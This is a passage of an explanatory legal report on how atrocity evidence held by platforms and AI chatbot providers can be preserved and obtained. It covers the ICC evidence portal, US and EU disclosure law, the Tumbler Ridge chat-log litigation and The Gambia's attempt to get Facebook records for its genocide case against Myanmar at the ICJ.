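| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |

These figures are more than six years old and do not measure the effect of content moderation alone. Some users deleted their own posts or made them private, and the error messages seldom showed the cause. Copies of missing posts may also survive elsewhere. When lawyers asked the investigative group Bellingcat for its material on the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, much of it had gone offline, but the group found other copies after a long search. However, an archive can count losses only among the items it saved, which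 excludes videos that a filter removed within minutes. The true loss of evidence could therefore be larger than the table shows.

A private archive can preserve some of the videos that disappear from platforms. In July 2019 Nick Waters, a Bellingcat investigator, found an unusually clear video of a 2015 airstrike in Yemen that Amnesty International believed had killed at least 55 civilians. The video had been on YouTube for years. Waters sent the link to a colleague, and by the next day the video was gone. YouTube would not provide a copy, but in 2020 Waters learned that the Yemeni Archive had one.

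Companies can keep content on their servers after removing it from public view. Facebook told Human Rights Watch that it kept removed content for a limited time, depending on the type of abuse, and YouTube restored at least one item two years after taking it down. But Human Rights Watch knew of no case in which a platform had given civil society groups or journalists access to removed content without reposting it. Similarly, an AI provider may keep records from a banned chatbot account that outside investigators can't access.

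Political pressure can also lead platforms to remove evidence. In early October 2025, YouTube deleted the accounts of three Palestinian human rights groups, with more than 700 videos, after the US government sanctioned the groups over their work with the ICC. YouTube confirmed that the sanctions were the reason, according to Mazurov and Valdez's *YouTube Quietly Erased More Than 700 Videos Documenting Israeli Human Rights Violations* (The Intercept, November 2025). Copies of some videos survived on the Internet Archive, Facebook and Vimeo, but nobody had a full index of what was lost.

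### Sending material to the ICC

People who have saved evidence can send it to the ICC prosecutor through OTPLink, a web portal that opened in May 2023 and replaced several older channels. According to the prosecutor's launch statement, AI tools help staff review submissions, and the system keeps a digital chain-of-custody record. That record can begin only when the file arrives, so the portal cannot fill the gap if a volunteer copied a clip carelessly two years earlier.

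At its launch, OTPLink accepted up to 1,000 files and nearly 4 gigabytes per submission, according to Just Security's *Digital Evidence Collection at the Int’l Criminal Court*. A chat history is mostly text and would easily fit. The Syrian Archive's 28-gigabyte database on chemical weapons attacks would have needed at least seven submissions. The interface was only in English, and many victims lack internet access or don't trust the court to protect them. Just Security also warned that a state could flood the system with false material, and that fear of fakes could make people doubt genuine evidence.

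People who cannot use the portal can send their communication by post. The Coalition for the ICC's *How to file a communication to the ICC-Prosecutor* advises senders to write in English or French, or otherwise in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish. The prosecutor's office may try to translate other languages informally, but these language preferences put a persecuted minority with its own language at a disadvantage.

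The rules on anonymity are unclear. Just Security described a portal that allowed anonymous submissions, but Dawn's *ICC sets up portal for submission of evidence of Israeli war crimes* quotes the prosecutor's office as requiring "an identifiable sender," at least for material submitted collectively or through an organization. To protect submissions, the portal also rejects devices and browsers without modern encryption, and the ICC's access notice warns that a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, may block the connection. Someone reporting on a dangerous government could have good reason to use a VPN.

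American sanctions now threaten the wider system. The United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself on October 9, 2026, having previously targeted individual officials and groups that worked with it, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). Anderson (2026) reports in *US sanctions against the ICC* that the court and its supporters have six months to respond to an ultimatum. It isn't yet clear how the new sanctions will affect OTPLink, the evidence portal that Microsoft and its partners helped to build. A deputy prosecutor had already said that the court was looking for alternatives to Microsoft, its main cloud provider (Middle East Eye, 2025). Lawyers' Rights Watch Canada (LRWC) reported in December 2025 that the earlier sanctions were discouraging civil society groups from cooperating with the court. An American AI company might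 be equally cautious about sending evidence to The Hague, even if it had preserved the evidence and wanted to help.

### Why the method does not reach chat logs

When the media officer types a prompt, the text goes to the provider's servers and the answer comes back to the officer's screen. Neither appears on a public page, so investigators cannot search for, monitor or copy them. The Syrian Archive could save videos because they were public for a while before they disappeared. Outside groups cannot do the same for a chatbot's conversations, so if the provider deletes them and the officer has kept no copy, no volunteer will have one either.

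The Protocol defines open-source information as what any member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorized access. A request means asking a state agency for public information under a freedom-of-information law. Asking a company to share its records voluntarily doesn't count, and neither does getting them through a court. An investigator who asks an AI provider for its records is therefore doing closed-source work, which depends on the company's consent or on legal powers.

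Users sometimes publish an AI chat through a public link or a screenshot, and investigators can then collect it like any other post. A screenshot is easy to forge, however, and an outsider can't compare it with the provider's original. If a hacker posted a provider's chat logs online, the logs would technically be open source under the Protocol, but legal and ethical limits might still prevent their use. Investigators are not allowed to use a leaked password to log in to the officer's account.

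Investigators might obtain some government prompts through freedom-of-information requests, since prompts written by US federal employees sometimes count as official records. But a government suspected of atrocities is unlikely to answer such a request honestly, the laws commonly exempt military secrets, and armed groups have no agency that handles requests.

### What the published output can reveal

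Outsiders can still collect the finished product, such as a broadcast, a poster or a video. They may be able to tell that an AI system helped make it, and occasionally which one.

A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI system adds to text, images or audio as it generates them. One method for text makes the system slightly favor certain words, in a pattern that looks random to a reader. A detector that knows the pattern counts how often those words appear. Detection works best on long passages and usually depends on a secret that the provider holds. Rewriting weakens the signal, and translation may erase it. If the officer drafted a script in English and a presenter read out a translation, little of the watermark would probably remain. Watermarks in images and audio can survive some compression and editing, so a poster might be easier to trace than a radio script.

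Content credentials are a signed label on a file that can name the tool that made the file and list later edits. A valid label is good evidence of which tool was used. But a screenshot doesn't carry the label over, and platforms may strip it along with other metadata. A file without credentials could have come from a camera or an AI system, or someone could have removed its label. A live radio broadcast has no file for the listener to inspect.

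Style is the weakest clue that AI wrote a text. Detectors look for statistical patterns common in AI writing, but people can write the same way, and users can ask a chatbot to imitate someone. OpenAI withdrew its own text detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy. Both models and detectors have changed since then, so that result may not apply to current tools. A court would still need to know a detector's error rate on texts like the one in the case, because results from English essays would be a poor guide to wartime radio scripts in another language.

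New rules may make watermarks and labels more common. According to its *Tech and Advocacy*, WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to document abuses, has commented on a draft code of practice on how AI providers should identify generated content and how platforms should label some of it. Better marking would make it easier to connect a poster to an AI system. It would not normally identify the person who used the system, and it would not reveal the prompts, including any that the system refused.

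An investigator could still use a watermark to find out which provider to contact. If the provider still had the data, it could then search for the account and stop its deletion. In the hypothetical case, if an investigator first heard the broadcast after the 30-day deletion period, the provider would probably have deleted the data already.

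## Who can compel an AI provider to hand over records

Suppose an investigator knows which American company's chatbot the media officer used, and the company still has the chats. The company will not normally release them on request, so the investigator needs the legal power to compel it, which depends heavily on who the investigator works for. An FBI agent may be able to get a warrant in a day, a German prosecutor could wait most of a year, and the ICC's prosecutor cannot compel the company at all.

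### A US warrant

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) bars some providers from disclosing the contents of users' communications, but it also sets out what American authorities must show to obtain them. Congress passed it in 1986, and it is hard to apply to modern services. A lawyer would take four steps to decide whether the provider could release the officer's records.

1. Decide whether the Act covers the company. It applies to electronic communication services, which let users send or receive communications, as email does. It also applies to remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing, as a cloud drive does.
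2. Separate content from non-content data. Content is information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. The officer's name, IP addresses and login times are non-content data.
3. Check whether the company may disclose the data voluntarily. It may release content if the user consents, for example, or to American authorities in an emergency that threatens life. No exception mentions the ICC or UN investigators. The rules on non-content data are much looser, because they stop the company from volunteering it only to American government bodies. As far as the SCA is concerned, the company could send the officer's login history to The Hague.
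4. If an American authority demands the data, check its paperwork. A subpoena is enough for names, payment details and connection records. Other non-content data requires a court order resting on specific facts. For content, the authority should have a warrant, which means persuading a judge that there is probable cause to believe the records contain evidence of a crime.

The Act's text still allows demands weaker than a warrant for some stored content. But a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution protects email, and large technology companies have insisted on warrants since then. OpenAI's policy is to give user content to law enforcement only under a valid warrant or its equivalent, according to Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has a vaguer policy that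 also mentions subpoenas.

A warrant is fast, and since 2018 it has covered data that an American provider stores abroad. The main obstacle in an atrocity case is finding a crime under American law to investigate. Federal courts can try a foreigner for genocide or war crimes committed overseas if the suspect is in the United States, but federal law has no general offense of crimes against humanity. If the media officer never enters the United States, the FBI has little reason to open its own case.

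### Whether the Act covers chatbots

All of this assumes that the SCA applies to chatbots, which is disputed. Pfefferkorn, who writes on surveillance law for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, argues that it does. She quotes a paper for the legal publication Lawfare by Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who agree. They use the Act's legislative history to argue that a prompt counts as the contents of an electronic communication even though no second person receives it. They also argue that AI companies are at least remote computing services.

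Pfefferkorn also compares chatbots to websites. When someone visits a site, their browser and the server exchange data, with no human at the other end. Courts have treated those exchanges as electronic communications for more than 20 years, and they have counted search queries and web form entries as content. On this view, a prompt is content because it is much like a search query, and the chatbot's answer is content as well.

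The website argument gives strong support for treating prompts as communications, but weaker support for treating the company as a covered provider. In *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001), a federal court in California held that Amazon did not provide an electronic communication service merely because customers sent it information through its site. A court could likewise treat OpenAI as the recipient of a prompt rather than its carrier. OpenAI seems more likely to fit the definition of a remote computing service. The Act's protection for such services extends to material created by "computer processing" of what a customer sends, which describes a chatbot's answer fairly well. But that protection applies only if the provider is not allowed to access the content for purposes other than storage and processing. AI companies commonly reserve the right to review chats for safety or to train models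 on them, so a court could find that the protection does not apply.

Federal agents have acted as though the Stored Communications Act applies to AI providers. A Homeland Security agent in Maine cited it when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, and the FBI used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts from xAI. Pfefferkorn treats the Maine application as something close to a government concession, but admits that the agent may have copied the language from a template. The xAI warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown. Neither warrant is much evidence that the Act covers AI providers, because a careful agent would get one even if the Act's coverage were doubtful, and the Constitution may require one anyway.

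### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The closest thing to a court test came from the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It was a domestic crime, but several public bodies and dozens of private plaintiffs have fought over the kind of record an atrocity investigator would want.

The shooter opened a second account after OpenAI banned her first in June 2025. On February 10, 2026, at age 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police to the banned account.

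British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI that same month for information about its practices and its chatbot's interactions with the shooter. The commissioner's office said the company did not comply. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the office opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce the information in September. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, and the case was still in litigation more than eight months after the shooting.

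The provincial government also asked OpenAI for the shooter's chat history, but its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that the company had refused, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). The province sued in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI's reviewers had recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders had overruled them. No court has tested that allegation. People who were at the school had already filed thirty complaints in the same court on September 2, as Bond reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where much of the evidence would be easier to compel.

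By autumn the plaintiffs' court filings quoted the chat logs, and the magazine *Mother Jones* had published parts of them. OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep the logs in the filings secret, citing the RCMP's continuing investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the SCA. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. American courts presume that the public may read court documents, so OpenAI had to give specific and compelling reasons for secrecy.

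Corley found that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for sealing, and the province opposed it. She called the reference to Canadian privacy law vague and noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest while the motions were pending. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the SCA applies to ChatGPT. She considered a blanket seal especially inappropriate because the press had already published many of the messages.

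The judge allowed narrow redactions. The filings were to become public on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. She gave the parties 14 days to discuss a proposal for keeping those under seal. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because a central issue in the case is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems. Some names also stay hidden for safety reasons, according to *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026).

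Corley decided only that OpenAI had failed to justify secrecy for documents already before the court. Lee, a Canadian lawyer, goes further than the ruling when he concludes from it that a company may disclose chats at its sole discretion. A better-argued brief could still persuade Corley or another judge that the SCA covers chatbots, and a district court's ruling does not bind other courts. Refusenik's *Federal Judge Forces OpenAI to Reveal Massacre Chatbot Records* (2026) describes the unsealed documents as complaints and briefs that quote the logs, so the order does not guarantee the public a complete history. The order also gave no police force or foreign government a right to the records.

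If later courts hold that the SCA doesn't apply, the federal ban on voluntarily disclosing content would no longer apply either, and a provider could in principle give the media officer's chats to a foreign prosecutor or a UN mechanism. Civil litigants could also subpoena content from the company, which courts have generally not allowed for services the Act covers. But an FBI agent's letter demanding preservation would lose its statutory force, because that power comes from the same Act. The federal duty to report child sexual abuse material applies to the same two categories of provider, so it might not bind chatbot companies either.

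### Requests from other countries

A foreign investigator can try ordering the company directly. Lee explains that Canadian police, for instance, can demand without a judge's approval that a company preserve data if they reasonably suspect an offense and think the data will help. To obtain the data, they need a judge's production order, based on reasonable grounds to believe that an offense took place and that the data will provide evidence of it. In 2018 British Columbia's Court of Appeal allowed such an order against Craigslist, an American website with no office in the province. Such an order can be hard to enforce if the company refuses and keeps its staff and money elsewhere. If the SCA applies, the company can also answer that American law forbids it to comply.

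The traditional alternative is mutual legal assistance. A German prosecutor investigating the officer would send a request through Germany's justice authorities to the US Department of Justice. Lawyers there would check it, often ask for more facts, and then take it to a federal judge. The judge can issue a warrant for the foreign case if the request meets the American standard of probable cause. The company then gives the data to the US government, which sends it to Germany.

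President Obama's review group on surveillance estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. That figure is old, but the steps are much the same today. American officials can also refuse to help punish speech that the US Constitution protects. Direct and public incitement to genocide is a crime in the United States too, so a request on that charge has a reasonable chance of success. If Germany charged the officer only with hate speech, the request could well fail.

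Ten months is much longer than a 30-day deletion period, but the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime and electronic evidence that the United States has joined, offers a partial remedy. A member state can ask another to have data preserved quickly, for at least 60 days, while it prepares the full request. Once that request arrives, preservation continues until the authorities decide on it. This would work well for the officer's account if the German prosecutor learned of the account within the 30 days. Countries outside the convention need another arrangement, which the UN cybercrime convention may eventually provide.

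### CLOUD Act agreements

The CLOUD Act of 2018 allows the United States to make agreements that let foreign authorities send orders directly to American providers. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. For these orders, Congress lifted the Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosing content to foreign governments. No American judge reviews the order, which can save months.

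Each order must concern a serious crime, identify a specific person or account, and have a reasonable factual basis. A judge or other independent authority in the issuing country must be able to review the order, and it may not target Americans or people in the United States. The agreement with Britain covers companies that let the public process or store computer data, which also avoids much of the argument over what a chatbot is. If the media officer had settled in Manchester, British police could probably use the agreement.

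Most countries that might prosecute the officer have no such agreement. They also cannot ask the British government for help, because the Act does not allow a partner to issue an order on behalf of a third government. The United States has been negotiating with Canada and the European Union for years. An agreement with Canada would have been useful after Tumbler Ridge, although it might not have covered the privacy commissioner's investigation, which is not criminal.

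### Irish subsidiaries and the EU's e-Evidence Regulation

OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish companies that take legal responsibility for European users' data. A prosecutor can ask the Irish company to cooperate. The prosecutor can also ask Ireland for legal assistance, and Irish police would then seek a court order under Irish law. Either route avoids the US Department of Justice, but the Irish company may reply that it doesn't control the account. That reply would be plausible in the case of the media officer, who signed up outside Europe and probably has a contract with the American parent.

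Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 18, 2026, a judge or prosecutor in one participating member state can now send an order directly to a provider's designated office or representative in another. The order can cover data stored anywhere, as long as the company offers the service in the EU. Every member state except Denmark takes part.

A European Preservation Order requires a provider to keep specified data for 60 days. The issuing authority can extend this by 30 days, and once it confirms that it has requested the data, the provider must keep them for as long as necessary. A European Production Order requires the provider to hand over the data within 10 days, or within 8 hours in an emergency. Only a judge or court can order the production of content, and the offense must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The order must also be necessary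 and proportionate, and the judge must have the power to issue a similar one in a domestic case. A provider that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover.

For a crime committed abroad, a judge who orders a provider to hand over content must also notify the authorities in the provider's host country, which will often be Ireland. Those authorities have 10 days to object, for example because the order would violate fundamental rights. They can sometimes object that the conduct is not a crime under their own law, but not for the serious offenses listed in the regulation, which include crimes within the ICC's jurisdiction.

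Two limits matter in atrocity cases. First, an order may conflict with American law. If the SCA forbids the parent company to release content to a foreign government, the provider can object, and a court in the issuing state must weigh the two countries' interests, which could take far longer than 10 days. Second, when a provider stores or processes data as part of infrastructure it supplies to a public authority, a judge can order it to produce content only if that authority is in the judge's own country. A German judge could order the chats from the media officer's consumer account, but probably not those of a foreign army that had bought its own service.

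### Does the regulation cover AI chat services?

The regulation does not mention chatbots. It covers electronic communications services, but in EU law the relevant kind carries messages between people, while a chatbot's user is talking to a machine. It also covers other online services that let users communicate with each other, or that store or process data for users, as long as storage is a "defining component" of the service. Its preamble gives cloud computing as an example and excludes services for which storage is merely incidental, such as online legal or accounting advice.

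A consumer chatbot that saves conversations, keeps uploaded files and remembers facts about the user probably passes this test. Users expect to return to old chats, and the company advertises memory as a feature. Group conversations, which OpenAI introduced in late 2025, are a second reason to include a chatbot because they let users write to one another. The case is much weaker for temporary chats, and weakest for an API under zero data retention. A provider could argue that a chatbot's defining component is generating text and that saved history is an extra.

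Ordinary accounts at the large chatbot companies are probably covered, but this is an inference from the regulation's wording. It has applied for less than four months, and there seems to be no ruling on this yet.

### The Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention

A 2022 protocol to the Budapest Convention would let investigators in one member state send an order directly to a provider in another for subscriber information, such as the name and payment details behind an account. The provider would have 30 days to answer. If it did not, the investigators could ask the provider's government to enforce the order. The protocol has a similar government-to-government procedure for traffic data, which includes connection times and IP addresses.

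The protocol's fast procedures cover content only in an emergency, meaning a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. The officer's prompts might qualify while the broadcasts were still going out, but not years later. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect and still lacked them in 2025. Members may also opt out of the direct requests to providers. The protocol could still eventually help with linkage evidence, since the name on a payment card may connect the account to the officer.

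### The International Criminal Court

The ICC prosecutor has no subpoena power over companies. Under Part 9 of the Rome Statute, the prosecutor sends a request to a state, explaining what evidence the office wants and why. The state obtains the evidence under its own procedures, for instance by having a national judge issue a production order, and sends it to the prosecutor. Member states must cooperate and can refuse only on narrow grounds, chiefly national security. The Statute sets no general deadline. If a member wrongly refuses, the court's judges can report it to the other members, or to the UN Security Council if the Council referred the situation. The judges cannot fine the state, nor can they fine a company for ignoring the prosecutor.

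The United States is not a member of the ICC and has no general duty to help it. A 2002 law, the American Service-Members' Protection Act, forbids American courts and agencies to carry out most ICC requests, but makes an exception for efforts to bring foreigners accused of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity to justice. The prosecutor's best option for getting an American provider's records is therefore likely to be Ireland, which is a member and whose courts have authority over the Irish subsidiaries. The ICC can't use the e-Evidence Regulation as a German judge can, because only authorities in participating EU states can issue orders under it. However, a participating state with its own case against the officer could use the regulation and perhaps share the results with the ICC.

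The policy on cyber-enabled crimes that the ICC prosecutor adopted in December 2025 does not oblige companies to hand over records, because a policy cannot create a duty that the Rome Statute lacks. CircleID's *ICC Cyber-Enabled Crimes and DNS Abuse* describes the policy as raising questions about infrastructure companies' accountability without regulating them. According to the prosecutor's special adviser, writing in Lawfare, the office invited companies to comment on the draft. The office can also ask companies for voluntary help with evidence. Wilmshurst and colleagues recommend that companies facilitate requests from both police and the prosecutor's office.

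The policy covers offenses against the administration of justice, according to ASIL. Under the Rome Statute, these include intentionally destroying evidence or interfering with its collection. A provider's employee could face a charge for deleting the media officer's chats to frustrate an ICC investigation, but almost certainly not for letting the 30-day deletion schedule run without knowing about any investigation.

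### American sanctions on the court

American sanctions make even voluntary help to the International Criminal Court (ICC) risky. An executive order of February 2025 let the government sanction ICC officials and forbade Americans to provide funds, goods or services to anyone sanctioned under it. Willful violations can lead to prison sentences of up to 20 years. Human Rights Watch reported that the United States sanctioned the court itself in October 2026.

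If the same prohibition applies to the whole court, an American provider might be supplying an illegal service by searching its systems for the officer's account and preparing the files for the prosecutor. The company could argue that the files are exempt, because the underlying sanctions statute excludes information and informational materials. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine blocked the government from enforcing the order against two human rights advocates, on free speech grounds. But a company's lawyers would be unlikely to rely on the exemption or the ruling without a license from the Treasury Department, and the same government that imposed the sanctions would decide whether to grant it.

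The Irish subsidiary is in a slightly better position, since sanctions of this type do not usually treat foreign subsidiaries as Americans. An Irish court order would also legally require it to comply. In practice, though, if the records are on the parent's systems and only staff in California can retrieve them, complying would still depend on work by Americans.

National prosecutors are not under these sanctions, so a provider can still answer a warrant or a European order in a German case against the officer. But legal assistance treaties often restrict the use of evidence to the case named in the request, so Germany might need American consent to pass chats it received from Washington to the ICC. It would not need that consent for chats that came through Ireland under the e-Evidence Regulation, although the provider might resist the original order more strongly if it expected the ICC to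 receive them.

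## The Gambia's attempt to obtain Myanmar officials' Facebook records

A state that sues another state at the ICJ has no suspect to charge, so warrants and criminal assistance treaties are of little use to it. The Gambia instead sought the Facebook records of Myanmar's officials under a US statute that lets foreign litigants ask US courts for evidence. It won at first, but a second ruling denied it the private messages. These are the leading rulings on whether a company must give banned users' data to a party in an atrocity case.

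### What Facebook removed and what it kept

In August 2018, a year after the clearance operations began, Facebook removed 18 Facebook accounts, one Instagram account and 52 pages, which together had almost 12 million followers. In October and December it removed another 425 pages, 135 accounts, 17 groups and 15 Instagram accounts. Some of the most popular pages had titles such as "Let's Laugh Casually" and "Beauty and Classic." Facebook concluded that people linked to the army covertly ran these seemingly independent pages to spread the army's messages. Boasberg (2021), the federal judge in Washington who decided the dispute, recounted the removals in *Application Pursuant to 28 U.S.C. 1782 et al v. Facebook, Inc*.

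Facebook preserved the data from the accounts and pages it removed, including the content, although no court had ordered it to. It said it did so because it routinely stores removed material in case a user appeals successfully, and because it thought the United Nations or a similar body might lawfully ask for this material. Under a 30-day deletion rule, Facebook would have deleted the first batch at about the time the UN Human Rights Council voted to create the investigative mechanism for Myanmar, the IIMM. The IIMM later asked Facebook to keep some of the content, a request that was possible only because Facebook had not already deleted it.

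### What The Gambia asked for

The statute, 28 U.S.C. 1782, allows a federal district court to order a person or company in its district to testify or produce documents for use in a foreign or international tribunal. Any "interested person" can apply. The Gambia qualified because it was a party to the ICJ case. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, it was the first state to sue under the Genocide Convention without having been directly harmed.

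An applicant who meets these conditions still has to persuade the judge to use the power. Under *Intel v. AMD*, a Supreme Court decision of 2004, the judge considers four things:

- whether the company is a party to the foreign case, so that the foreign tribunal could order it to produce the evidence
- whether that tribunal would accept American help
- whether the applicant is trying to get around the tribunal's own limits on gathering evidence
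- whether the request is too intrusive or burdensome

The first of these favored The Gambia, because the ICJ has no authority over Facebook.

On June 8, 2020, The Gambia applied for 12 categories of documents and communications, both public and private, from pages and accounts linked to Myanmar officials. It also sought sworn testimony from a company representative and the records of the internal investigation in which Facebook had connected the covert pages to the army.

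Each item would have provided different evidence. The public posts showed what the army told its pages' followers. Private messages might have shown who ordered the posts and why. The investigation records could show how Facebook knew that a humor page belonged to the military, and a witness could answer questions about Facebook's method.

### Two readings of "backup"

Facebook replied that the Stored Communications Act forbade it to release private content. Both sides agreed that Facebook was an electronic communication service, and for such services the Act protects messages in "electronic storage." That term means either temporary storage while a message is in transit, which neither side thought relevant, or storage "for purposes of backup protection." The case therefore depended on whether a banned user's messages that remain on Facebook's servers are a backup.

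Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui ruled for The Gambia on September 22, 2021. He defined a backup as a spare copy. Facebook held the only copy once it had removed the accounts, he reasoned, so that copy was not a backup and the Act did not protect it. He also found that this narrow definition fit the limited protection Congress had meant to give.

Faruqui called Facebook's appeal to privacy "rich with irony," according to Robertson's *Judge orders Facebook to hand over Myanmar officials’ hate posts*. He also reasoned that the officials had meant even their nominally private pages to reach the public. That reasoning is persuasive for a page designed to attract followers, but much less so for a direct message from one officer to another.

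Facebook objected, and on December 3 Judge Boasberg reversed the part of the order that covered private communications. He found that dictionaries define a backup as a copy or a reserve, whether or not the original survives. He doubted that electronic messages have a meaningful original, since even the recipient gets only a copy. He also relied on a 1986 congressional report written on the assumption that a provider's copy would stay protected after a subscriber deleted the message. He thought it would make little sense for the protection to end because the provider, rather than the subscriber, had deleted it.

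His best argument was that if removing an account ended the Act's protection, a provider could end it whenever it liked by banning someone, and could then give that person's messages to anyone, including a government. Faruqui's reading would have helped The Gambia, but it would also have left Facebook free under the Act to give a banned dissident's messages to Myanmar's army. The Gambia answered that such fears were overblown. They may have been for Facebook in 2021, but the rule would have applied to every provider of this kind.

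Boasberg's argument from the word "backup" is weaker. According to the hearing transcript, the removed data stayed on the same servers, in the same place and format. He treated it as a duplicate, but it sounds more like the only copy, with access turned off. He also cited *Theofel v. Farey-Jones*, a 2004 appeals court decision that supports a broad reading of "backup." But the judges in that case added that a remote service does not hold messages as a backup when it is the only place the user keeps them.

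The result was also odd, because Facebook had kept the data partly so that it could answer a lawful request from an international body. Boasberg cited this purpose in explaining why the data counted as a backup, so a decision to save evidence for the United Nations helped keep it from a party to a case in the UN's own court.

Boasberg acknowledged that, as far as he knew, no earlier case had dealt with content the provider had deleted. His ruling does not bind other courts, so a judge elsewhere could adopt Faruqui's view. Congress could avoid choosing between the two views by adding an exception for international tribunals that requires a judge's approval. Banned users would still be protected against everyone else.

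### What Facebook still had to produce

By the time Boasberg ruled, Facebook had committed to producing public posts and their metadata. He therefore decided only whether the company could release private pages and messages.

| Request | Faruqui, September 2021 | After Boasberg's ruling, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts and metadata | Facebook must produce them for removed accounts | Facebook had agreed to produce them |
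| Private pages and messages | Facebook must produce them for removed accounts | The Act forbids disclosure |
| Internal investigation records | Facebook must produce them unless privileged | Not reversed, but arguments over scope on hold |
| Sworn testimony from the company | Refused as unduly burdensome | On hold |

The investigation records may have mattered as much as the private messages. They were Facebook's own documents, so the Act's ban on disclosing users' communications would normally cover only the parts that quoted private messages. The records could also have explained how the covert pages were linked to the army, which the posts concealed.

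Almost 18 months passed between The Gambia's application and Boasberg's ruling, and the two sides still had to negotiate over the rest. The evidence survived the delay because Facebook was already preserving it. Section 1782 lets a court order a company to produce records it has, but an applicant who waits a year and a half for a ruling can't rely on it to keep the company from deleting them on schedule.

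### How the evidence reached the Court anyway

While Facebook was resisting The Gambia's request, it also began giving material to the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar. In August 2020 the mechanism's head, Nicholas Koumjian, complained publicly that the company had not shared the evidence it held, and Facebook made a first disclosure later that month. By late 2021 it had handed over about 1.5 million pages in 13 disclosures. The Gambia did not accept this as a substitute, because the mechanism has no power to hold Myanmar accountable.

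Boasberg did not say how much of the 1.5 million pages was public. On his reading of the Act, Facebook could give account data and public posts to both the mechanism and The Gambia, but could give private messages to neither. The mechanism's published findings on the military's pages are consistent with this limit, since they rest on posts and account data and did not require reading private messages.

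The Human Rights Council had called on the mechanism in June 2020 to cooperate with the ICJ. The mechanism gave both sides its Facebook report and eight other reports, on subjects such as the detention of Rohingya, the seizure of their land and the army's Western Regional Command. It also supplied an affidavit from Koumjian and notes of meetings with two military defectors. Both sides relied heavily on its material, according to IIMM's *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (2026).

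After failing to get everything it wanted through an American court, The Gambia got an expert report analyzing Facebook data through the UN. But the UN mechanism's list of shared materials mentions only the report, not the underlying data. Without that data, experts for both Myanmar and The Gambia would have found it hard to repeat the network analysis and check it for mistakes.

### The January 2026 hearings

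The ICJ heard the case from January 12 to 29, 2026. The Gambia called three witnesses and an expert, and Myanmar called one witness. *International Court* (Hunt, 2026) reported that The Gambia's lawyers argued that, before the crackdown, the Rohingya had been "targeted for destruction" by hate campaigns run through fake Facebook accounts. Myanmar maintained that its army had been fighting terrorism after attacks by an insurgent group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army.

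*Myanmar's Rohingya People Called 'Muslim Dogs' Before Attacks, ICJ Hears* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Jessica Jones, a lawyer for The Gambia, cited a video that appeared on Facebook in August 2017. In it, a soldier said, "We will clear the villages where those animals live," and urged people who could carry a sword to do so. An investigator who saved this public video in time could show what the soldier said without Facebook's help, though account records could help identify who posted it.

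The Gambia also had an affidavit from a senior executive at Meta, Facebook's parent company. A commentator quoted by TRT World said it confirmed that the company had removed several pages for promoting hate and violence, including the page of the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. The affidavit is a limited substitute for the testimony that Faruqui had refused to order, because it doesn't let lawyers ask follow-up questions. It is good evidence that the pages existed and that Facebook removed them, but much weaker evidence of genocide, since Facebook's rules prohibit a lot of speech that no court would treat as evidence of an intent to destroy a group.

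### What weight the judges gave to Facebook

*The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide keyed to the judgment's paragraphs, lists what the Court decided on November 19, 2026, besides finding genocide. The judges accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. They also found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide by civilians who joined the attacks, to punish those responsible and to pass the laws that the Genocide Convention requires. The Gambia lost on one of the four kinds of genocidal act it alleged, measures to prevent births.

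The Facebook material was supporting evidence. *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) reports that the Court described a network of 43 pages and more than 10,000 items of hate speech on 36 of them between July and December 2017. The page of the commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers. The judges treated the campaign as circumstantial evidence of genocidal intent and found that, along with discriminatory laws, it had "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence."

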